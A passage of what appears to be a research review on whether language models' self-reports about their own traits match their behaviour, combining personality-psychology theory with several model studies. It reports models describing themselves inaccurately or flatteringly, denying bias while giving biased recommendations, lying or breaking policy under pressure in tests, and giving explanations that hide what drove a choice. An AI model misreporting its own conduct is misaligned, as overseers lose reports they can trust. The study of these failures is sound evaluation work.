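| Responsiveness | .18 | .68 | .26 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .55 | −.18 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .78 | −.18 | −.11 | .63 |
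| Boldness | .10 | .70 | .14 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .56 | .71 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | | | .13 | .51 |

People and judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of .51. The models' self-reports barely correlated with people's ratings (.09, 95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). The ratings clearly contained information about the models, so noise in them can't explain most of the gap.

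Models' self-reports of guardedness didn't match the ratings from people or judges, even though this trait had the most reliable human ratings and the closest agreement between people and judges. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average.

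This result has a possible weakness, because only four of the 20 prompts were meant to bring out caution. On those four, self-reported guardedness correlated .35 with people's ratings, but the interval runs from −.05 to .62, so the evidence that self-reports do better on relevant prompts is weak. For responsiveness, the correlation fell to −.42 on the four prompts meant to bring it out, but the human ratings of those responses were too unreliable for this to mean much.

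Deference was hard to test for a different reason. Every model strongly denied being deferential, with average scores between 1.01 and 1.98 on a five-point scale, which left few differences between the models' self-reports to compare with the judges' ratings. The judges also disagreed with one another most about deference, so the trait may be poorly defined.

Verbosity is the exception, with a correlation of .40 out of a possible .56. The interval for this correlation includes zero, but a further check supports it. When Contreras ranked the models separately on each prompt, verbosity was the only factor for which self-reports were related to people's ratings on average (.22).

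Contreras also compared self-reports with counts of features in the responses, which need no rater. Self-reported verbosity correlated .12 with the number of words, .26 with the number of disclaimers and .35 with the number of offers to do more. Only the last correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, and barely so. Counts can also be invalid. A count of phrases meant to detect refusals correlated −.42 with people's ratings of guardedness, apparently because it picked up polite deflections, so Contreras didn't use it as evidence.

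The self-reports didn't even agree across formats. The statements and the scenarios covered the same 12 topics but ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. Having only five scenarios per topic probably made those scores noisier. Still, each model's answers to the statements were almost identical from one set of runs to the next. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the questionnaire was highly reliable, but its validity was in doubt before anyone looked at behavior.

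### How many human ratings would be enough?

The human scores were based on a median of 37 ratings per model, which gave a reliability of .62 for guardedness but only .31 for deference and verbosity. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of .80 would take about 90 ratings per model for guardedness and about 330 for the other two. The extra ratings would have to cover new prompts, because collecting more opinions about the same few responses, like rerunning one prompt, would not be enough.

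Better ratings would not solve the shortage of models. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .40.

### Do judges and self-reports share a bias?

On responsiveness, self-reports correlated .53 with the LLM judges' ratings and only .18 with people's. A company that checked its models' self-reports only against LLM judges might conclude the self-reports were fairly accurate. Contreras suggests that training may have given the judges and the models they rate a common idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. A model that describes itself that way would then get high ratings from the judges, whether or not people found it responsive.

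The difference between .53 and .18 is far from certain. A significance test gives p = .042, but responsiveness was one of five factors, and correcting for that by multiplying by five raises p to .21. People's scores were also noisier, since they rated 300 responses and the judges rated nearly all 2,500. Correcting for unreliability raises the .18 to .26, which narrows the gap.

Contreras also tested whether a single underlying quality could explain the correlations among self-reports, judges and people. If that quality were all the three had in common, the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least the product of the other two correlations, about .32. The observed correlation of .18 is .14 lower, but the 95% interval for the shortfall runs from −.07 to .36, so chance could account for it. An earlier version of the analysis appeared to rule out a single underlying quality,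 but Contreras then found that some items had been scored in the wrong direction.

Surface features don't seem to explain why the judges' ratings agree with the self-reports. The two correlated at .67 after Contreras adjusted for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Any bias they share would involve something harder to count.

The evidence is clearer that judges share habits with one another. Their ratings of verbosity correlated .87 with the number of words in a response, compared with .44 for people's ratings. The judges also agreed fairly well with each other on verbosity (average correlation .66). Much of this agreement may come from the judges rating long answers as wordy, whereas people seem to consider whether the extra words were needed.

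### Why more judges may not help

A simple calculation shows what a shared bias does to an average. Suppose each judge's rating is the sum of three independent parts. The trait being rated has a variance of 1, a bias common to all the judges has a variance of 0.5, and each judge's private error has a variance of 1.5. Averaging over k judges divides only the private error by k, so the variance of the average is:

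1 + 0.5 + 1.5/k

With ten judges, the variance of the average rating is 1.65. The trait and the bias together make up 1.5/1.65 of this variance, or .91, so the judges appear reliable. But the average correlates only 1/√1.65, or .78, with the trait.

Now suppose a model's self-report contains nothing about the trait. Half of its variance is the judges' shared bias and the other half is noise, so its total variance is also 1. Its covariance with the judges' average is 0.5, the variance of the bias, and its correlation with that average is 0.5/√1.65, or .39. The table repeats these calculations for other numbers of judges:

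| Judges | Reliability | Correlation with the trait | Correlation with the empty self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | .58 | .29 |
| 3 | .75 | .71 | .35 |
| 10 | .91 | .78 | .39 |
| 100 | .99 | .81 | .41 |

Adding judges makes their combined ratings more accurate, but the correlation with the trait never exceeds .82. It also makes the empty self-report look more accurate. Correcting for the judges' unreliability has the same effect, raising the self-report's correlation with their ratings from .39 to .41, because the correction removes each judge's individual errors but not the shared bias.

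Human raters who don't share the judges' bias can reveal the problem. Suppose their average rating has a reliability of .47, as it did for responsiveness. With ten judges, the judges' ratings would correlate .53 with the human ratings and .39 with the empty self-report, and the human ratings would correlate zero with the empty self-report. Contreras's results for responsiveness (.59, .53 and .18, in the same order) look somewhat like this, though 25 models are too few to tell whether the explanation is the same.

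Measuring several traits helps detect a bias shared by judges and self-reports if the bias is general. If both favor whatever sounds like a good assistant, a model's self-reported responsiveness will also correlate with the judges' ratings of other desirable traits, and these correlations will appear in the matrix. A shared mistake about only one trait would not produce this pattern, so detecting it would require a rater or measure without that mistake.

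People have biases too, and may for instance mistake confidence for competence, but their ratings are a useful check because their mistakes are likely to differ from the judges'. Human ratings are also expensive, so it makes sense to have people rate a sample of the responses and to use judges for the rest on the traits where the two agree. When Contreras compared people and judges on the same 300 responses, their average ratings of the 25 models correlated .78 for guardedness, .62 for responsiveness, .57 for boldness, .53 for verbosity and .38 for deference. These correlations are probably a little high because he chose the responses to cover the full range of the judges' scores. Judges could reasonably do most of the rating of guardedness, but a study of deference would still need people.

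## Are some traits easier to check than others?

People and LLM judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, but much less about which were deferential. Personality psychologists have found similar differences between traits in people and have two main theories about them. David Funder's realistic accuracy model (1995) describes what has to happen before an observer can judge a trait correctly. Simine Vazire's self-other knowledge asymmetry model (2010) predicts whether the target or an observer will judge a given trait more accurately.

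### From a trait to an accurate judgment

Funder's model has four steps: the target does something relevant to the trait, the behavior is available to the observer, the observer detects it, and the observer uses it correctly. W. W. Norton's textbook illustrates them with courage. People rarely get a chance to be brave, but suppose a man runs into a burning building and rescues a family. This behavior is relevant to courage. It is available to a neighbor only if she is there, and she detects it only if she is paying attention. She must then interpret it correctly, as courage and not, say, as ignorance of the danger.

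A judgment is accurate only if all four steps succeed. If each succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed 41% of the time.

In a language model, the closest thing to courage may be a willingness to tell users what they don't want to hear. A request to polish a business plan that leaves out half the rent can reveal this trait because it gives the model a reason to speak up, whereas a request for a soup recipe does not. If the model mentions the missing rent in its reasoning but not in its reply, someone who reads only the reply can't tell whether the model overlooked the problem or left it out. A rater with the full record will still miss the omission without checking the figures. And a blunt warning is weak evidence of the model's usual conduct if a company's system prompt told it to be harsh.

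According to W. W. Norton, most attempts to improve people's judgments of personality have focused on the last step, by teaching judges to reason better. Trying to improve ratings of models only by choosing a more capable LLM judge is a similar approach. A better judge may detect more and interpret it better, but it cannot rate behavior that the prompts never brought out.

The textbook recommends watching people in situations that bring out the trait. A party reveals more about extraversion than a bus ride, where almost everybody just sits. In one experiment, observers judged neuroticism more accurately after watching people give a short speech on camera than after watching them in a relaxed setting. Similarly, a prompt that every model answers in the same way is of little use for comparing them.

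### Observability depends on the records

Observability, or how much a trait shows in behavior that others can see, affects the middle steps of Funder's model. In people it depends mostly on the trait, since others can hear a person talking but not worrying. It matters most when observers have seen little of the target. In Connelly and Ones's pooled results, strangers agreed with self-reports far less about emotional stability than about extraversion, while the difference was small for family members.

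For a model, observability also depends on what the developer records and who can read it:

| A model's claim about itself | What a rater would need to see |
|---|---|
| "I write long answers" | A few replies |
| "I run code to check my results" | Tool calls, the model's requests to run a program or search the web |
| "I consider other answers before replying" | The reasoning it writes first, which may not reflect how it reached its answer |
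| "I treat men and women alike" | Many pairs of replies to requests that differ only in gender |

A user who sees only replies can check the first claim but may have to trust the model on the second. The developer can check both. The last claim is hard for any single user to check, because a letter that describes a woman as warm may be fair to her. The bias appears only when someone compares it with the letters the model writes for similar men. Unlike a friend's private worries, some of a model's hidden behavior becomes easy to observe once someone logs it or runs the comparison.

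### When does the target know better?

Vazire's theory also uses observability, along with evaluativeness, which is how strongly people regard a trait as good or bad. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) predicted that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, because only they have access to their thoughts and feelings. Vazire also predicted that others would be the better judges of highly evaluative traits, because people have too much at stake to be objective about their own intelligence or looks.

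To test this, she had 165 participants rate themselves and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. To provide independent criteria, the participants also took an IQ test, joined a group discussion with no appointed leader, and gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010). The experimenters looked stern throughout the speech. Coders then watched the videos for signs of anxiety, such as nervous movements of the hands and mouth, as Vazire explains in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*.

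The results mostly fit the predictions. Self-ratings were more accurate than friends' or strangers' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem, which belong to neuroticism. All three kinds of rating were about equally accurate for talkativeness and assertiveness, which belong to extraversion. Friends rated intelligence and creativity, which Vazire groups as intellect, more accurately than the participants themselves did.

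Vazire writes in *Knowing Others and Being Known* that friends' ratings were often more positive than self-ratings, but were still more accurate because friends gave the highest ratings to the most intelligent people. Self-ratings of these traits had almost no relationship to the test results, because some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves.

The theory's two rules can also conflict. *An English list of trait words* gives "intelligent" as an example of a trait that is hard to observe, which should favor self-ratings, but intelligence is also highly evaluative, which should favor ratings by others. In Vazire's study, evaluativeness seems to have mattered more. It is an open question whether the same would be true of other desirable traits that are hard to observe, such as honesty, which is among the traits people most want to check in a model.

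### Have the predictions held up?

The evidence for observability is better than the evidence for evaluativeness. In *Do People Know How They Behave?*, Gosling, John and colleagues (1998) studied 88 business students who spent 40 minutes in small groups deciding how to divide bonus money. The students then reported how often they had done each of 34 acts, and observers counted the same acts on videotape. Agreement was higher for more observable acts, such as reminding the group of its time limit (a correlation of .34 across the 34 acts), but was unrelated to evaluativeness (−.06).

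Neither figure is conclusive. With only 34 acts, a correlation of .34 is barely distinguishable from zero. Gosling and colleagues also warn that their list had few neutral acts and only one extremely positive one, which made it a poor test of evaluativeness. But the content of the acts made a large difference. Among the 12 acts that observers could count reliably, the average correlation between students' reports and observers' counts was .61 for acts related to extraversion, .44 for conscientiousness and only .16 for agreeableness.

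Agreeableness was also harder to check in daily life. In *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?* (Sun and Vazire, 2019), 248 people wore audio recorders for a week and rated their own current personality four times a day. Observers rated the same periods from the recordings. Self-ratings and observer ratings rose and fell together for extraversion and conscientiousness, but the evidence for agreeableness was weaker.

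Agreement was also low for neuroticism, as Singal (2018) reported in *Most of us have some insight into our personality traits*, which describes an earlier version of the study. Sun and Vazire explained the two low results differently. They suggested that people lack insight into how considerate they are, since being considerate is a matter of outward conduct. For anxiety, which is mostly internal, they suggested that the observers hadn't heard enough to judge it. Both explanations are plausible, but they assume that people know their feelings better than their conduct, so the study isn't independent evidence for that assumption.

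The most detailed test of the theory on abilities contradicted most of its authors' predictions. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested 233 Austrian students aged about 14 and 215 aged about 18 on six abilities. Each student also rated their own abilities, and two randomly chosen classmates rated them. These are the correlations with the test scores:

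| Ability | Self, age 14 | Classmates, age 14 | Self, age 18 | Classmates, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | .08 | .26 | .19 | .28 |
| Numerical | .43 | .46 | .53 | .36 |
| Spatial | .10 | .14 | .31 | .16 |
| Creativity | .34 | .22 | .32 | .28 |
| Managing one's own emotions | .37 | .02 | .39 | .13 |
| Managing others' emotions | .46 | −.01 | .48 | .19 |

Verbal ability fits the theory, at least among the younger students, whose classmates judged it better than they did themselves. Creativity doesn't fit, because these students judged their own at least as well as their classmates did, whereas friends judged it better in Vazire's study. The students also judged their numerical ability well, although being good at mathematics is surely desirable. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that school gives students a lot of feedback on such abilities. If so, evaluativeness may distort self-reports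 mainly where people get little feedback.

The design favored the students, who rated themselves on each ability right after taking the test for it. Random classmates also know a student less well than the friends in Vazire's study did. But the same pattern appeared repeatedly in the team's later work, which *Believing in one's abilities* summarizes. Others often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did, while both had some insight into the person's creativity and numerical ability. On this evidence, people have blind spots about only some desirable traits.

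### What makes a trait evaluative for a model?

Vazire attributes distorted self-ratings to people's desire to think well of themselves. A model's self-reports could be distorted without any such desire, because post-training rewards some answers over others, including some about the model itself. For a model, an evaluative trait would be one that post-training has made it more likely to claim or deny, regardless of how it behaves.

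This would distort self-reports differently from the human bias. People's errors about their own intelligence went in both directions, which scrambled the ranking. Models that went through similar training would probably err in the same direction. A uniform error would leave their ranking intact, except that scores bunch up at the ends of a rating scale. In Contreras's study, all 25 models denied being deferential so firmly that their self-reports barely differed.

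Early evidence that models slant their answers came from Salecha and colleagues (2024), who varied how many Big Five questions a model saw at once. The more questions a model saw, the easier it was to tell that they came from a personality test, and the more flattering its answers became. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 standard deviations, relative to the variation among people. Rewording the questions and shuffling their order didn't remove the effect. Reversing their meaning only reduced it, so a habit of agreeing could not explain all of it.

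Han and colleagues have since linked flattering answers to training more directly, by comparing models before and after post-training. But neither result shows that a model's description is false, because the model's conduct may have improved too. Models' self-reports aren't always flattering, either. The agents that Song and colleagues studied correctly said that they usually didn't check their first result.

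### Sexism, racism and morality

The best way to find out whether desirable answers are misleading is to compare them with behavior. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, did this for traits about as evaluative as any. They gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, and paired each questionnaire with a task that people might really give an assistant:

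- **Sexism:** The models wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with the same ages and occupations. The researchers counted words from lists of gender stereotypes, such as words about confidence and leadership for men and warmth for women.
- **Racism:** The models recommended neighborhoods to people moving to large American cities. The researchers compared the neighborhoods that white and Black users received when their requests were otherwise identical.
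- **Morality:** The models gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. An LLM judge recorded whether the advice favored a particular value, such as loyalty or respect for authority.

The questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores, for example, tended to have higher racism scores (.47). But the scores did not predict behavior. Their correlations with the tasks were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative. Models that most firmly rejected racist statements tended to steer Black and white users apart the most. Within a model family, larger models often had lower racism scores but made more biased recommendations.

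The correlation of .47 between the two questionnaires may therefore have little to do with prejudice. A model that rejects offensive statements of any kind would get low scores on both. Campbell and Fiske warned about this shared-method problem, which only the letters and recommendations revealed.

Jung and colleagues offer the possible explanation that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger a model's guardrails, the training that makes it avoid objectionable content, while a request for a reference letter does not. They did not test this, and they mention the multiple-choice format as another possible cause. Some of the questionnaire scores were also unreliable. When they reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the items about sexism.

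The behavioral measures have limits too. All the letters were for someone called Kelly or Joseph, and counting words is a crude way to measure sexism. A model could sincerely reject a hostile claim about women, so far as "sincerely" applies to a model, and still habitually call women warm. The behavioral comparison also included only 16 models, because one couldn't follow the task instructions. With so few, a correlation has to reach about .50 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. The study is good evidence that a low score on these questionnaires doesn't guarantee fair treatment, but weaker evidence that low scores go with worse treatment.

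### Can a test detect distorted answers?

Clinical psychologists have long assessed people who distort their answers, for example to win custody of a child or to avoid prison. Their questionnaires therefore include validity scales, which psychologists check for signs of distortion before interpreting the rest. The L scale of the MMPI-3, a widely used clinical test, counts claims to uncommon virtues. Someone who claims a great many of them is probably presenting an idealized picture of themselves.

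*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapted the idea to models' reports of confidence. Twenty models answered 524 questions. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct. The paper then used six indices to detect patterns that would make these choices uninformative. Its version of L, for instance, is the share of wrong answers that a model kept. If a model keeps nearly every answer, its choices don't help readers tell which answers to trust.

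The screening flagged DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B as invalid. Among the other 16 models, the correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being right averaged .18 and was significant for 14. Among the four flagged models, it averaged −.20.

Much of that contrast follows from the screening rules, though Cacioli treats it as the main evidence that the screening works. One rule flags any model that withdraws a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. In such a model, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right is negative almost by definition. Three of the four flagged models fit this rule. The four models' average of −.20 also comes almost entirely from DeepSeek-R1, at −.80, since the other three were close to zero. The more useful finding is that most models' choices about which answers to keep carried a little information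 about their accuracy.

In the same study, Qwen 80B Think, which has extra training in step-by-step reasoning, kept 97% of its wrong answers, while a version of the same model without that training kept 78%. DeepSeek-R1 differed in the opposite direction, withdrawing far more of its right answers than its sister model did. This suggests that training can change what models report about their confidence, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a general direction. Cacioli conjectures that training on human preferences rewards confident answers.

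None of the indices can screen a model's description of its own traits, because they all rely on its responses to questions with known answers or on comparisons between models' choices to keep an answer. A closer copy of the clinical scale would test whether a model makes claims that no truthful model could make, such as never having made an arithmetic mistake. Even that test might detect few inaccurate self-descriptions, because many models readily say that they can make mistakes, and a model that passed could still misdescribe how often it refuses harmless requests.

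### Why is caution misreported?

Caution is the best test of whether the two theories apply to models, because it is easy to observe. But in Contreras's study, the models' self-reports of caution were unrelated to the ratings.

This is consistent with Funder's model, which concerns observers, because the observers did well. But it shows that observability isn't enough to make an AI model's self-report accurate. People can usually report their own easily observed traits as well as others can, because they were there when the behavior happened and remember at least some of it. An AI model answering a questionnaire in a new conversation normally can't look back on its earlier replies, so high observability may help the raters without helping the model.

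Evaluativeness is a possible but untested explanation for the misreports. Developers don't want assistants that refuse harmless requests, so post-training may have taught models to describe themselves as open and helpful whether or not they are. This would explain why some models called themselves less guarded than average when people rated them as more guarded. But it doesn't easily explain why self-reports came closest to people's ratings on verbosity, since unrequested disclaimers and long introductions are also faults. The mismatch in guardedness could also have arisen because few of the prompts gave models any reason to be cautious.

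The design that Gosling and colleagues used for people could help settle the question. Raters would score many model behaviors on how visible each one is and how desirable it is in an assistant. Researchers would then check whether self-reports are less accurate for the more evaluative behaviors. Five broad factors are too few for this, and even with the 23 habits in Song and colleagues' benchmark, researchers could detect only a correlation above about .41.

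Such a correlation would still leave the role of training uncertain. To test it, a developer could give the same questionnaire and behavioral tasks to one model at several stages of post-training. If training made it desirable to claim low caution, the model's self-reported caution should fall faster than its actual caution. If both fell together, the self-reports would reflect a real change in the model's behavior.

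## Does a model's self-description contain anything specific to that model?

A model's self-report can be correct without containing anything specific to that model. If most assistants seldom refuse harmless requests, a model's report that it seldom refuses them is probably correct, even if it reflects only what the model learned about assistants in general. To test for self-knowledge, researchers have to check whether a model's self-description fits that model better than it fits others.

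### Being right about the typical person

Psychologists ran into this problem when they tested how well people judge one another. Suppose three people have these levels of four traits, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Kind | Hardworking | Talkative | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cleo | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

A judge who has never met Ana, Ben or Cleo could rate each of them 6, 5, 4 and 1 on the four traits. Those ratings correlate .94 with Ana's profile, .93 with Ben's and .94 with Cleo's. Even a judge who gives Ana Cleo's numbers by mistake gets a correlation of .83. The correlations are high mostly because the judge knows that people are usually more kind than hostile.

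Subtracting the average from both profiles removes that advantage. Ana is one point more hardworking than average and one point less talkative. The confused judge called her one point kinder than average and one point less hardworking, and the two sets of differences correlate −.50. The judge who called everyone average has no differences left to correlate. Both judges had high normative accuracy, which means being right about someone because the description fits the typical person, but no distinctive accuracy. Distinctive accuracy means being right about how someone differs from the typical person.

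The distinction goes back to *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954). The paper considers a judge who fills in a questionnaire the way they think another person did, and splits the judge's error into four parts. Stereotype accuracy depends on how well the judge predicts people's average answer to each item. Differential accuracy depends on how well the judge predicts who departs from that average, and on which items. The other two parts concern whether the judge's ratings are too high or low overall, and whether the judge can tell which people give high answers in general.

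Cronbach illustrated this with eight job candidates who had interviewed one another. Their predictions of the average answers correlated .74 with the real averages, but they were generally poor at telling individual candidates apart. Eight people are too few to generalize from, as Cronbach says, but the mathematics is more useful. It shows that a judge who draws sharp distinctions between people on weak evidence can make larger errors than one who treats everybody as average, even if the distinctions are partly valid. A language model that has no record of its own behavior may likewise be most accurate when it describes a typical assistant.

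Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, warns that two personality profiles can look similar because both are typical, which can confound studies that compare them. The remedy is to report generic agreement separately from agreement specific to the person. In *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others*, people's self-reports correlated .47 with their mothers' ratings across traits, and .29 after the researchers removed the average profile. For friends, the correlation fell from .41 to .23. Much of the agreement was generic, but mothers and friends also knew something about the particular person. According to *Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of online dating, the average profile is also favorable, so a generic description tends to sound flattering.

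A self-description that is the same for every model can't correlate with differences between models, so it can't produce a correlation in a comparison across models, such as Contreras's comparison of 25. It can still produce a correlation across one model's situations, because models may find the same situations difficult.

### The same question about "you" and about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar designed their study around this problem, although they don't use the terms normative and distinctive. They ran nine behavioral tests. In one, a user disputes a correct answer. In others, an exam awards extra points for an answer the model believes is wrong, a system prompt pressures the model to lie, or an airline customer asks for something company policy forbids. Each test covered 7 to 33 situations, and they correlated forecasts with measured rates across those situations.

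The study has 12 model entries. Six are small or mid-sized models. The other six come from three more capable models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers chose the wording of their questions on one set of situations, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the forecasts once on a separate set.

The important comparison is between asking how often "you" would act in a certain way and asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlations between the answers and the target model's behavior.

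| Information provided | Question about "you" | Question about AI in general | Answers from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | .04 | .16 | .10 (average of their self-reports) |
| The target's record in other situations | .19 | | .28 (an outside model reading the same record) |
| The exact test items | .24 | .28 | .35 (average of their self-reports) |

More information produced better forecasts. But when the exact items were shown, asking about AI in general worked at least as well as asking about "you". The 95% confidence interval for the difference rules out an advantage for "you" of more than about .03.

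The .35 for other models' self-reports is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because it comes from an average of several models' answers, in which separate errors partly cancel. A single model's answer would be at a disadvantage even if it contained some self-knowledge. In a fairer one-to-one comparison, a model's item-by-item forecasts correlated .27 with its own behavior and .25 with the behavior of other models. The forecasts therefore had some normative accuracy but almost no distinctive accuracy.

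One objection is that a model asked about AI in general might imagine what it would do itself. The generic question would then draw on self-knowledge too, and the comparison would hide that knowledge. Preliminary data on exam questions provide some evidence that this happens. When models forecast the scores of other models by name, their forecasts fitted their own scores (.28) better than those of the models they were asked about (.21). Reading a question probably starts the same processing as answering it, which affects the forecast whichever model it is about. But if this effect were large, both kinds of forecast would fit a model's own behavior much better than that of other models, and in the final test they didn't.

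Blandfort and Pawar also ran a check, on only the six smaller models, that resembles the subtraction in Ana's case. They took the difference between a model's answer about itself and its answer about AI in general, then tested whether it matched how the model's behavior departed from the average of the other models. In four versions of the test, the correlations ranged from −.03 to .05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

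Models also forecast behavior no better from their own records than from other models' records. The researchers had six models read some of their own and one another's measured rates and forecast the rest. The forecasts correlated .24 with behavior when the record was the model's own and .25 when it was another model's.

### How much was there to know?

These results would mean little if the models all behaved alike, since a generic description would then be the whole truth about each of them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of a model's behavior was specific to it:

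specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models. The ceiling c is the highest correlation possible given the noise in the measured rates. Dividing r_pool by c corrects for that noise. Squaring the result gives the share of the reliable variation that the other models' behavior accounts for, and the rest of that variation is specific to the model.

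If r_pool is .80 and c is .90, their ratio is .89 and its square is .79, so about .21 of the reliable variation is specific to the model. Without dividing by c, the estimate would be 1 − .64, or .36, because it would count some of the noise as specific to the model.

The estimated share varied greatly between tests. It was about .04 for exam questions, because models found the same subjects hard, and about .10 for taking points for wrong answers. A lack of distinctive accuracy on these two tests is almost no evidence about self-knowledge. The share was .76 for demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, and about .97 for breaking the airline's policy.

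The airline figure comes from only seven situations per model, so the demographic test, with 33, is the most informative. On this test, the models seemed unaware of much that they could have known about their own behavior. When they could see the exact items, their forecasts about "you" and about AI in general both correlated .26 with behavior. However, self-forecasts still correlated .15 with behavior after the researchers allowed for what the other models did. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, but it could also come from reading the items carefully, which would help predict any model's behavior.

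The formula gives only an upper limit on what a model could report. For example, a model might react consistently to an odd detail of phrasing in a way that no self-description could capture. The estimate also depends on which other models are compared. Comparing closely related models would make each one look less distinctive.

### What the word "you" changes

Asking about "you" rather than AI in general did change the level of the models' forecasts. For harmful behaviors, forecasts about "you" were 15 percentage points lower when the models saw only a description and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. For exam questions, where a high rate reflects well on the model, forecasts about "you" were higher.

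Part of this apparent self-flattery may come from how models interpret the question. When asked what they would do, they often stated a policy ("I would not") and gave a rate of exactly zero, but they were more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar paired the answers item by item and found that in 27% of pairs, the answer about "you" was zero and the answer about AI in general was higher. The reverse occurred in 3%.

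The generic question gave less biased forecasts on average, which is why Blandfort and Pawar recommend it, but its individual forecasts were no more accurate than those from the question about "you". The typical error was 27 percentage points for the generic question and 25 for the other. Given only a description, models overestimated how often AI in general takes points for wrong answers by 31 points, and underestimated how often it misuses tools under pressure by 35. Errors in opposite directions like these partly cancel in an average.

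The more capable models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four tests suitable for the comparison, their self-reports were .02 more accurate than those of the smaller models. The interval runs from −.12 to .17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

### Can training add self-knowledge?

Models may describe themselves generically because their training has never rewarded them for anything else. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, training them further on a narrow set of examples. The examples concerned how much more readily a model endorses a behavior when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is, a habit that varies between models. Each example showed the model some questions of one kind and the rate at which it had said yes to similar questions.

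All four became better at predicting this habit on new topics. The correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's forecasts and its behavior rose from .46 before the training to .93 afterward. But the training also changed the habit, so the models had learned about behavior that was already out of date. Qwen2.5 72B's new forecasts matched its old behavior (.95) better than its new behavior (.85). Llama's new forecasts matched its new behavior (.93) much better than its old behavior (.74), although Blandfort and Pawar describe the mismatch as a general problem and give Llama as the clearest case.

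Training mostly helped on the kind of question the models had trained on. Self-reports did improve on the demographic test, but here too some of the gain was generic. For Gemma 4 31B, the correlation between self-reports and behavior rose by .41. During the same training, the correlation between Gemma's behavior and the other models' average rose by .12, because Gemma had become more typical. Subtracting .12 from .41 leaves a gain of .29 that may be specific to Gemma. The other three models' gains, calculated the same way, were between .07 and .14.

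### The case for privileged access

Other researchers have found that models have access to some information about themselves that outsiders don't, which philosophers call privileged access. Researchers test for it in models by checking whether a model can answer questions about itself better than another model given the same information.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict properties of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model still predicted those properties better than the second did. It also continued to predict its own replies well after further training had changed its behavior, which is hard to explain if it had only memorized facts about its old replies.

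Blandfort and Pawar question the comparison because the second model saw only a limited number of examples and might have done better with more. Siyuan Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raises the separate possibility that a model may predict itself better than an unrelated model does simply because it resembles what it is predicting. If a person's identical twin could predict their choices as well as they could, the person's own predictions would not be evidence of private access.

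Song's study compared each of 21 open models with others that had nearly the same internal knowledge. The models answered questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical. The study checked these answers against the probability the model assigned to the sentence, which researchers can read directly from the network. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than a very similar model's answers did. This is good evidence about grammar and word prediction, but a model might still have access to other facts about itself.

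The best recent evidence for privileged access concerns models' explanations of their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured how much 18 models' explanations helped five other models predict what the 18 would answer. It used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two possible heart patients who differ in one or two respects. Most of the cases came from real records.

To compare models that are easy and hard to predict, the researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the room for improvement:

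normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 80% is a normalized gain of 10/30, or 33%. The models' explanations produced normalized gains of 11% to 37%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This reduced the gain for every family:

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage of own |
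|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |

The advantages are small but clearly above zero. Some model families could have drawn on reasoning they wrote before answering, which the other models never saw. Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning, but they had an advantage too. Another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of it was generic.

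Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, and cited a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

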